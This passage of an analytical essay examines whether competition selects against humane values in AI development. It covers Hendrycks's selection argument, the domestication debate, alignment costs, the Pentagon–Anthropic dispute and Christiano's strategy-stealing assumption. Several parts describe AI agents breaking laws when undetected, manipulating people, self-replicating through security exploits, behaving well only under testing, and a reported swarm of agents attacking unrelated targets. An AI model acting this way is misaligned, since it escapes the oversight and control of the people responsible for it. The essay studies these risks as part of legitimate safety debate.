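The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical case. Farming produced more food than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

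On this account, which he considers a plausible reading of the evidence, farming fits the six premises well. Groups lived in different ways. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, and the larger farming groups could take more land. Children mostly lived as their parents had, no authority could halt the process, and it had thousands of years to run. But the process selected for a practice, and hunter-gatherers who took up farming may have kept their gods, stories and loyalties. The case is good evidence that competition can destroy a way of life that most people would have kept, but weaker evidence that it changes what people ultimately care about.

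Modern states seem to be a counterexample, because they keep many practices that appear to make them less competitive. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. If they relaxed these restrictions, they could use more energy without the medical bills and lost working hours caused by pollution from fossil fuels. He admits that the example is controversial and invites readers to supply their own. Political constitutions and world religions have also lasted a very long time without any obvious competitive advantage.

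How much the nuclear example counts against the argument depends on whether the restrictions make a country poorer by a fixed proportion or slow its growth. If they make it 2 per cent poorer than it would otherwise be but do not affect its later growth, it will stay 2 per cent poorer and selection will never remove it. If they slow its growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, its economy will take about 700 years to halve relative to its rivals', and civilian nuclear power is only about 70 years old. A practice with a small economic cost can therefore survive for a long time even if every premise of the argument is true.

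Assadi gives two reasons why selection looks weak today but may not stay weak. The first is that most modern societies live far above subsistence, so they can spend their surplus on things that bring no competitive advantage. If there is a limit to how much wealth people can extract from a given stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop rising. Population growth could then push it back down to subsistence, which would make the wealth of the last few centuries a brief exception.

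The prediction depends on populations continuing to grow, but the trend among humans is the opposite. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that birth rates have fallen sharply in many countries. The prediction is more plausible for digital minds, which could copy themselves whenever spare computing power was available.

Assadi's other reason is the speed of technological change. The old complaint that generals always fight the last war makes sense only if the next war will be very different. When technology changes this fast, an institution that suits current conditions doesn't have time to spread through the whole world before those conditions change. If progress eventually slows or stops, selection will have time to work. This is a forecast about a possibly distant future, so someone worried about the next fifty years can accept it without concluding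 that selection will do much harm in that time.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems themselves, rather than to the states, companies and other owners of AI discussed so far. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. AI development arguably meets all three, since many different systems exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and people copy those that work best.

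Hendrycks illustrates the danger with a story he calls speculative. Companies give their AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits on how to pursue them. Most tell their agents not to break the law, but some less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the looser rule may rarely break the law, but it does better than the others whenever a crime would be useful and hard to detect. Managers who have gone months without correcting an agent stop checking its work. Later they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

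In this scenario, agents that manipulate people and gather influence do better still, and companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people no longer influence what those successors are like. A new generation could take minutes, so millions or billions of generations might pass in a human lifetime. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, less altruistic ones built by others would outcompete them.

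"Selfish" has a broad meaning here. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it does not know what a human is. A mechanical loom would also be selfish by that standard. Selection for machines that replace workers seems very likely, but mainly because employers want such machines. The claim that AI systems will come to resist human control is much stronger and needs separate support.

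### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions do not specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them as fully as evolution in the wild does, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting whether AI will be selfish.

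They call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this test AI is domesticated. People decided which systems to develop, release and discard, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. People also had reasons to reject any system that seemed deceitful or power-seeking. Engineers make large changes to systems at once and borrow ideas from competitors, so a selfish trait is less likely to build up gradually from one generation to the next.

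Market competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear energy, which has become one of the safest sources of power under rules that some analysts consider excessive. They grant that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand its workings less well, but they point out that farmers bred crops and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA.

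Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar view from the theory of living systems. Natural selection has given organisms a drive to keep themselves alive. He argues that a language model has no such drive because it produces answers for people and takes its goals from them. Users' demands are the selective pressure, so AI evolves to be useful, and its likely fault is sycophancy. Heylighen cites cases of people who developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions or despair. These cases make domestication less reassuring, since users can select for AI that pleases but harms them.

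The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with livestock fails. Breeding cows for milk does not make them harder to manage, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets humans control other species. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Even if a company selects for docility, users who download and modify its models may select for the ability to hold people's attention or evade filters.

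Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed human champions without becoming any harder to control. He argues that many people selecting for different things are still breeders, as thousands of farmers and dog owners were. He thinks it plausible that some AI systems will one day escape and reproduce on their own, and he agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to wipe them out would favour the ones best at hiding, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping the defenders.

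Chess programs are a limited comparison, because they cannot copy themselves to other computers or deceive their owners. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite research in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions and made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. But a system that can copy itself could move from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem one. They add that breeders can test only how an AI behaves, so even careful selection may miss a rare and catastrophic failure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable threshold for when an AI system has become too capable of evolving, which the distinction between breeders and ecosystems does not provide.

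Hendrycks is right only if people lose control over which AI systems spread, or if competition pushes them into choosing systems that seek power. The tendency to seek power must also survive retraining and redesign from one generation to the next. Boudry and Friederich's view requires that people control how AI systems are copied and can tell an obedient system from one that behaves well only during tests. People must also keep wanting AI that is safe for others, even when a rival gains by wanting something else.

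Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality while keeping full control of its reproduction. If armies with more lethal AI win wars, and companies with less scrupulous AI win customers, selection will act on the armies and companies themselves, however obedient their AI is.

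## What restraint costs a competitor, and what it earns

An army or company can gain on its rivals by doing what they refuse to do, and it gains faster the more the refusal holds them back. Carlsmith distinguishes the disadvantage of having to direct AI toward a goal from the disadvantage of pursuing the goal itself. Better engineering may reduce the first by making AI easier to direct, but it won't help a company that loses customers to a rival because it forbids its AI to lie and the rival doesn't.

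### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from making an AI system aligned. Early measurements suggested that it might shrink as models grew. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained language models of several sizes on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The small models became worse at a range of standard tests, while the largest did at least as well as before. But *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning.

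*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives more exact figures for a related safeguard, filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block help with, for example, chemical weapons. In tests, the filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent, and the model refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that added only about 1 per cent to the computation.

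Even the original overhead was small compared with the industry's growth in computing power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If the power available for running models grew as fast, a company would make up a 24 per cent overhead in about seven weeks.

These figures cover harms that developers already know how to recognise. Nobody has measured what it would cost to align a system whose work people cannot check.

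### Waiting for human approval

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole.

Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company can release models more often without its capabilities growing faster. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would keep oversight of the process (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping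 Build Itself*, 2026).

The 88 per cent figure does not show whether the human share improves the work or only delays it. An engineer who notices that the AI is solving the wrong problem improves the work, but one who approves a correct change after it has waited all weekend has only delayed it. To measure how much of the share is useful, Google would have to compare the same work with and without the engineers. Most of it was probably useful in October, because Google has a strong commercial reason to remove people who add nothing.

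As machines get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed to make a change. If a change takes eight hours of machine work and two hours of human review, a rival that skips the review finishes in eight hours instead of ten.

| Machine speed | Time with review | Time without review | Rival's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.25-fold |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 hours | 48 minutes | 3.5-fold |
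| 100 times faster | 2.1 hours | 5 minutes | 26-fold |

If the careful company reviewed only one change in ten, the 26-fold advantage would fall to 3.5-fold. It would fall further if the AI could do other work during a review. The full penalty applies only when each step depends on the one before, as it may when one model helps build the next.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. A month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Share-sale filings list every risk that lawyers can think of, so this one is weak evidence of how much restraint would hurt the company. But it does suggest that a company can regard human control as both necessary and commercially dangerous.

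### Employing people and providing for them

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

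Keeping humans involved can make results worse, as it did in one experiment on medical diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors who had access to GPT-4 often failed to benefit from its better answers. However, real patients don't arrive as written summaries, and the experiment did not measure the value of examining them or of having somebody to hold responsible.

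These studies used AI that is now far out of date. As AI improves, people will presumably make the results worse on more and more tasks where they once helped.

Wages are a further cost. Suppose they make up 60 per cent of a firm's spending, and machines can do the same work for a tenth of the price. A rival that replaces its whole staff cuts its total spending by 54 per cent. The first firm could use the same machines and still pay its staff, who would no longer work. It would spend 6 per cent more than before, but it would work as fast as its rival. If speed decides the contest, paying people who no longer work may therefore put a firm at less of a disadvantage than keeping them in their jobs.

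Carlsmith does not think that protecting human work by restricting competition is the right goal in the long run. If people are to live well without working, someone must pay for it out of what the machines earn. (Whether they would have any power to insist on this is a separate problem.)

Money spent on welfare can't be reinvested. Suppose one country reinvests 30 per cent of its output and another reinvests 20 per cent because it spends more on its people. If every dollar invested adds 10 cents a year to output, they grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year, and the first country doubles its size relative to the second in about 70 years. If automated factories were productive enough for every dollar invested to add a full dollar a year to output, the countries would grow at 30 and 20 per cent, and the same doubling would take just under nine years.

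So far, welfare spending has been a much smaller handicap than this arithmetic suggests. The rich countries of the OECD spend about a fifth of their national income on social programmes, roughly as much as they invest. Yet the economic historian Peter Lindert found in *Growing Public* (2004) that large welfare states had not grown noticeably more slowly than small ones. Part of his explanation was that the large ones chose taxes that did little damage to growth and spent much of the money on health, schooling and other things that made people more productive.

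That part of the return would disappear if the economy no longer needed workers. Saving more could also give a country a lasting growth advantage if, as Davidson suggests, it could use its output to build more AI systems and robots.

### Time to test and reflect

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

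A company that delays one model by six weeks ends up six weeks behind, but a company that delays every model grows more slowly. If a rival builds a new generation every 26 weeks and a careful company takes 28, then after seven years the rival will have built 14 generations and the careful company 13. The gap would be smaller if the careful company's researchers could use the older model productively while they waited.

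Waiting can also cause harm unrelated to the race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators met to consider emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring them to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

The same paper gives an opposite example. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course. The time people spent deliberating helped in that case, and a state that cut it to match a faster rival might have started a nuclear war.

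### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier that limits how its AI may be used loses customers who won't accept the limits. A customer may also punish the supplier, as the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) did in its dispute with Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

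That autumn, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government business. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

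Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage.

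Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's annual value. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

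Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. Their conduct was also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, and on 4 March, after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose such wide penalties.

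On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. They reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for, and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

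The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed, writing that the law did not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. The appeals court was worried instead about refusals that come from Claude's training, which require no such access. Lin's evidence seems more relevant to the two limits that caused the dispute, because they were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

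Both rulings were still in force in mid-November. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order to contractors remain blocked. Government lawyers had already backed away from that order, telling the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

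On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

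Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The company still prospered. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its filing, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. On 19 November it went public in the largest share offering on record and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

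This is good evidence that a company can keep some limits and survive the anger of a very powerful customer, though it is weak evidence that doing so does a company little harm. The California court suspended most of the penalties within a month, and Anthropic had one of the best models in the world to sell to other customers. A smaller firm that depended on government contracts might have given in. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and some may now avoid setting limits.

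### When restraint pays

Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety. The idea is plausible where customers bear the cost of failure. Suppose one AI agent saves a bank $10 million a year, and a less careful one saves it $11 million but has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. The careful agent is worth more to the bank, because the other saves an extra $1 million a year but adds $2 million a year in expected losses.

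But the bank has a reason to buy the careful agent only if it can tell the two agents apart and expects to pay for the loss itself. If the loss would fall on strangers, the bank will expect to pay only if they can sue or a regulator can fine it. Such liability helped make flying safe, but it has had little chance to work on AI agents. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. By his account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so there was little to sue for, but he believes a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

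Trust may also help a company find partners and staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's case, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their support suggests that a company can earn goodwill by keeping its limits, even among its competitors' employees. It doesn't show that any of them would change jobs or accept lower pay for that reason.

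Buyers may also disagree about what reliability means. Anthropic saw refusing to let Claude control weapons as a way to prevent errors. The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Restraint earns money when the buyer wants it, but people under surveillance don't buy the surveillance software, so a developer that protects them can expect little reward from its buyers.

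### Whether free societies win

A broader argument is that free societies have beaten their rivals despite their restraints. In *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), the political scientist David Lake found that democracies had won about four fifths of their wars since 1816. He argued that because democratic governments take less from their citizens for themselves, their societies are richer, support their governments more willingly and can put more into defence. He also argued that democracies tend to join forces against expansionist autocracies.

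In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won 76 per cent of their wars and 93 per cent of those they started. Dictatorships won 60 per cent of the wars they started. Reiter and Stam argued that leaders who must face voters avoid wars they are likely to lose, and that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative and under better officers. They rejected Lake's view that democracies win through greater resources or stronger alliances.

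The 93 per cent comes from 14 victories in 15 wars. Even if the wars were independent of one another, that result would be consistent with a true rate as low as 68 per cent.

Michael Desch, in *Democracy and Victory* (2002), replied that many of the wars were not fair tests of democracy. Some were gross mismatches, and in others democracies fought alongside autocracies, as they did with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He concluded that a country's type of government hardly matters to whether it wins, after accounting for its power and other advantages.

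Alexander Downes, in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), objected that Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had not treated countries that joined a war later as a separate group. When he included draws and separated out the later joiners, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also pointed to Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the Vietnam War in 1965 despite doubts about winning it, partly because he feared that giving up would hurt him politically at home.

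The economic evidence is somewhat stronger. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent over the next 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The result is an average, and China has grown much faster than most democracies without becoming one.

On balance, the record gives little support to the idea that free societies are too soft to compete, and only moderate support to the idea that freedom makes them win. Many of the proposed advantages of freedom also depend on people. Voters could still punish a leader who lost a war fought by machines, though they might care less if few of their own soldiers died. Soldiers' initiative would no longer matter in such a war, nor would citizens' willingness to work and pay taxes if the state got its revenue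 from automated industry.

Carlsmith doubts more generally that the success of liberal economies and governments over the past hundred years should reassure us. He calls this record "a little underpowered as a study of the space of possible political strategies". A century of history has tested only a few kinds of state, many of them neighbours, allies or imitators of one another, and some untried system could be both harsher and more competitive. Those who expect autocracies to win with AI have no better data, since no state has yet run an economy or an army that did not need its people.

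## Whether actors with humane values can copy their rivals' strategies

A free society that fears losing to a harsher one could adopt its rival's methods while the contest lasts and return to its own goals afterwards. If this always worked, humane values would be no handicap. The best-known version of this idea is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

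The strategy-stealing assumption is that for every plan by which an unaligned AI could gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous plan that would gain them about as much. If this is true, and people control 99 per cent of the world's resources while unaligned AI controls 1 per cent, then people would end up with about 99 per cent of the influence, as Christiano hopes. The influence must also be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

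The strategy-stealing assumption requires only that a good plan exists for both sides, not that one side copies the other. An actor that waited to see each of its rival's moves before copying it would always be one move behind. The term comes from the mathematics of games such as noughts and crosses, where the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If such a win existed, the first player could make an extra move and then use the same plan.

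Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can earn it in the same way as an unaligned one, and the only difference is who receives the profits. Other plans depend on how common an actor's values are. For example, favouring partners who share your values works better if there are many of them, so a majority can copy this plan from a minority, but not the other way round.

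If actors can copy their rivals' strategies, differences in values need not change anyone's share of resources. Suppose one state wants to fill the solar system with cities, another with wilderness and a third with statues of its founder. All three build the same factories, guard them in the same way and reinvest at the same rate. Their shares stay the same, and their values make a difference only when they stop expanding and start using their resources for what they want. The argument about selection depends on the premise that some values reduce an actor's power, and that premise would be false.

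The assumption implies that actors with humane values can keep a large share of resources if they start with one, but it doesn't explain how they would get it. A commenter on Christiano's essay was unsure how people would come to hold 99 per cent, since the usual worry is that developers fail to align AI and deploy it anyway. In that case, unaligned AI might hold most of the resources from early on.

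### The symmetry argument

Christiano relies on a proof by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's game, players choose actions and then divide a prize of fixed size. An unknown fact about the world may affect the result, but the rules treat all players alike, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

Suppose one of 100 players is an AI and the other 99 are people. Each person can choose an action by the same method as the AI, even if the method involves chance. All 100 are then in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the prize, and the people together can expect 99%. The people don't need to know the unknown fact, because it affects everyone alike, or to coordinate, because each of them copies the AI separately.

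The result is weaker when the larger group does not divide evenly into copies of the smaller one. If the AI side had 30 players and the people had 70, the people could form two teams of 30, with 10 players left over. The three teams of 30 would expect equal shares, so the AI side could expect at most a third. The people could count on two thirds of the prize, slightly less than their 70 per cent share of the players.

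A group with 60 per cent of the players can count on only half the prize, and in some games it gets no more than that. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and everyone who picks the more popular colour pays a dollar, which the others share. Two allies who pick different colours always win money from the other three. If the three all pick blue, the allies gain $3 between them, and if the three split two to one, the allies gain 50 cents. If every player also received a dollar for taking part, the prize would be fixed at $5, and the majority of three could get at most $2.50.

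Copying rivals' strategies is a good defence for humane actors who begin with most of the resources, but it may not protect those who begin with a minority of them. Taylor describes a game in which only players who make the most popular choice share the prize. If there are 1,000 options and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of matching it.

The fixed prize matters because it makes one player's loss always another's gain. But a real war can destroy most of what the sides are fighting over, and a threat to start one can be worth more than any share of the resources. Taylor also points out that to copy a rival's strategy, people must know it and be able to use it in their own circumstances. A plan to mine a particular asteroid is of little use to a state that can't reach it. People would have to copy a general method for turning one's circumstances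 into resources, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to extract such a method from a rival's behaviour.

### Goals that are easy to specify

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers the alignment problem the most important. If every sufficiently intelligent AI ended up trying to make paperclips (the standard example of a pointless goal), building such an AI would be an excellent plan for anyone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else.

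Institutions may have a milder form of the same bias. If large organisations work best when they pursue something measurable, such as quarterly sales, people who care about sales have an advantage over people who care about friendship. Christiano is less worried about this than about AI, because companies mostly use their power to pay wages and dividends, which people then spend as they like.

Simple goals may also make alliances easier. Two AI systems with precisely stated goals could agree on a compromise between those goals and act as one. Human factions might take longer because they would argue over who should run a joint venture. Christiano thinks people could handle such disputes fairly well, for instance by dividing the proceeds equally or holding a lottery for control.

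Rival human groups that use the same AI would all suffer if nobody could align it. But a government that wants only territory and obedience may find it easier to specify its goals, and to check whether they have been met, than one that wants its citizens to flourish.

### People who need protection

An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat against it. But they might be able to attack the power stations and factories it needs, so the advantage could go either way. An aligned AI has a further weakness if its goal is to do whatever a particular person wants. An enemy can defeat it by killing that person, or redirect it by changing their mind.

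Christiano suggests that in an extreme case people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed. He thinks this would work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and most people would hate it. Protecting people from manipulation could require even greater sacrifices, because they might have to stop talking to one another except under strict controls.

The plague threat matters mainly in a contest between AI and people, because two states with similar populations are about equally exposed to it. But a state that minds losing a city less than its rival does can take risks the rival won't.

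Persuasion affects human rivals more directly. It may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to a subtle set of values, and this could matter even without powerful AI. Values also change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble had little hope of making his descendants carry out very specific wishes for the future, but if he trusted them to be wiser than he was, he only had to keep civilisation going. Christiano worries less about generational change, partly because he respects the judgement of future generations. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing power to a new generation optional.

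### Threats, risk and time

Suppose one group holds 99 per cent of the world's resources and another holds 1 per cent. The smaller group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The larger group cannot copy this strategy, because it would lose 99 per cent if the world were destroyed, while the smaller group would lose only 1 per cent. Giving in would leave the larger group with 50 per cent instead of nothing. It might do better to build a reputation for never giving in, or to prevent small groups from acquiring weapons that could destroy the world. Christiano has no firm view of how serious the problem is but can imagine it being a big deal. Human groups could make such threats as easily as AI could.

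Reckless actors can also use methods that cautious ones refuse. For example, a technology might double its user's resources but carry a 10 per cent chance of ending the world with each use. The world would have a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven uses, and if it did, the reckless actor would have 128 times its original resources. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because causing extinction on purpose seems far easier than causing it by accident. He adds that this is a fact about technology that could change.

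Greater patience may be the most ordinary source of advantage. If the AI with 1 per cent of resources spends everything on influencing the future, and people spend a tenth of their 99 per cent on it, the AI ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time gain, which a majority could recover by taxing savers. He would be right if people set aside their long-term resources once and then invested them as well as the AI did. If they instead spent nine tenths of their income on other things every year, the AI's advantage would keep growing. Robin Hanson argues similarly in *On Evolved Values* that people may choose to pursue their current values, but must accept that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior".

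Christiano replied that people who care less about the long term will naturally have less say in it. A commenter, Wei Dai, objected that people might on reflection wish they had cared more, and that by then much of the future's value could be lost.

The table lists all eleven failures. The middle column is an assessment for this comparison, and the last one gives Christiano's view.

| Possible failure | Does it affect rival human groups? | Christiano's view in 2019 |
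|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to align | Yes, if one group's goals are easier to specify | The most important failure |
| Institutions favour some goals | Yes | Real, but less worrying than AI |
| Simple values make coordination easier | Somewhat | Probably not a big problem |
| People must stay alive | Mostly affects people facing AI | A lasting weakness, with costly remedies |
| Enemies can manipulate people | Yes | Possibly harder to avoid than physical danger |
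| Some values spread more easily | Yes | More important than the dangers to individuals |
| Values change between generations | Yes | Much less worrying than other drift |
| Threats to destroy value | Yes | Unsure, but could be serious |
| Recklessness | Yes | Probably not a big deal |
| Competing uses for resources | Yes | Probably a small effect |
| Civilisations may be simulations | Unclear | Strange, but no obvious failure |

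Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from, as long as one also studies how it fails. Twenty-three readers of the essay recorded a probability that the approximation is good enough. Their median answer was 28 per cent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent. These readers were volunteers on a specialist forum, so their answers mostly show how much interested people disagree.

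Wei Dai mainly questioned how people could use a strategy they don't understand. A safe AI is supposed to accept correction from its user, but if it also respects the user's mistakes, it will lose to an AI that simply pursues its goal as well as it can. Christiano answered that the user could tell the AI to acquire influence that the user can direct later, and let it work out how, rather than giving a specific instruction such as starting a car company. Dai replied that Christiano had earlier defended the safety of AI that followed much narrower instructions. Christiano said he had been describing methods for training a system under a smarter overseer, and that the final system would serve what its users would want on reflection. That answer makes copying rivals' strategies possible in principle, but it depends on an alignment method that had not yet been shown to work.

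### Burning a galaxy for speed

Carlsmith's locust, which values growth and consumption for their own sake, is a harder case for the assumption that humane actors can copy their rivals' strategies. When it reaches a new galaxy, it burns the whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1 per cent faster. Neither a humane actor nor a paperclip-maker can do that without destroying the resources it came for.

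Whether they should burn it anyway depends on how much territory the extra speed wins. Suppose two actors start to spread through empty space at the same moment, one of them 1 per cent faster than the other, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. The slower one gets a sphere about 100 times as wide as the distance between their starting points, and the faster one gets everything outside it. If they start 10 million light years apart, the sphere is a billion light years across. In a region 20 billion light years across, the slower actor would get about one part in 8,000 of the volume.

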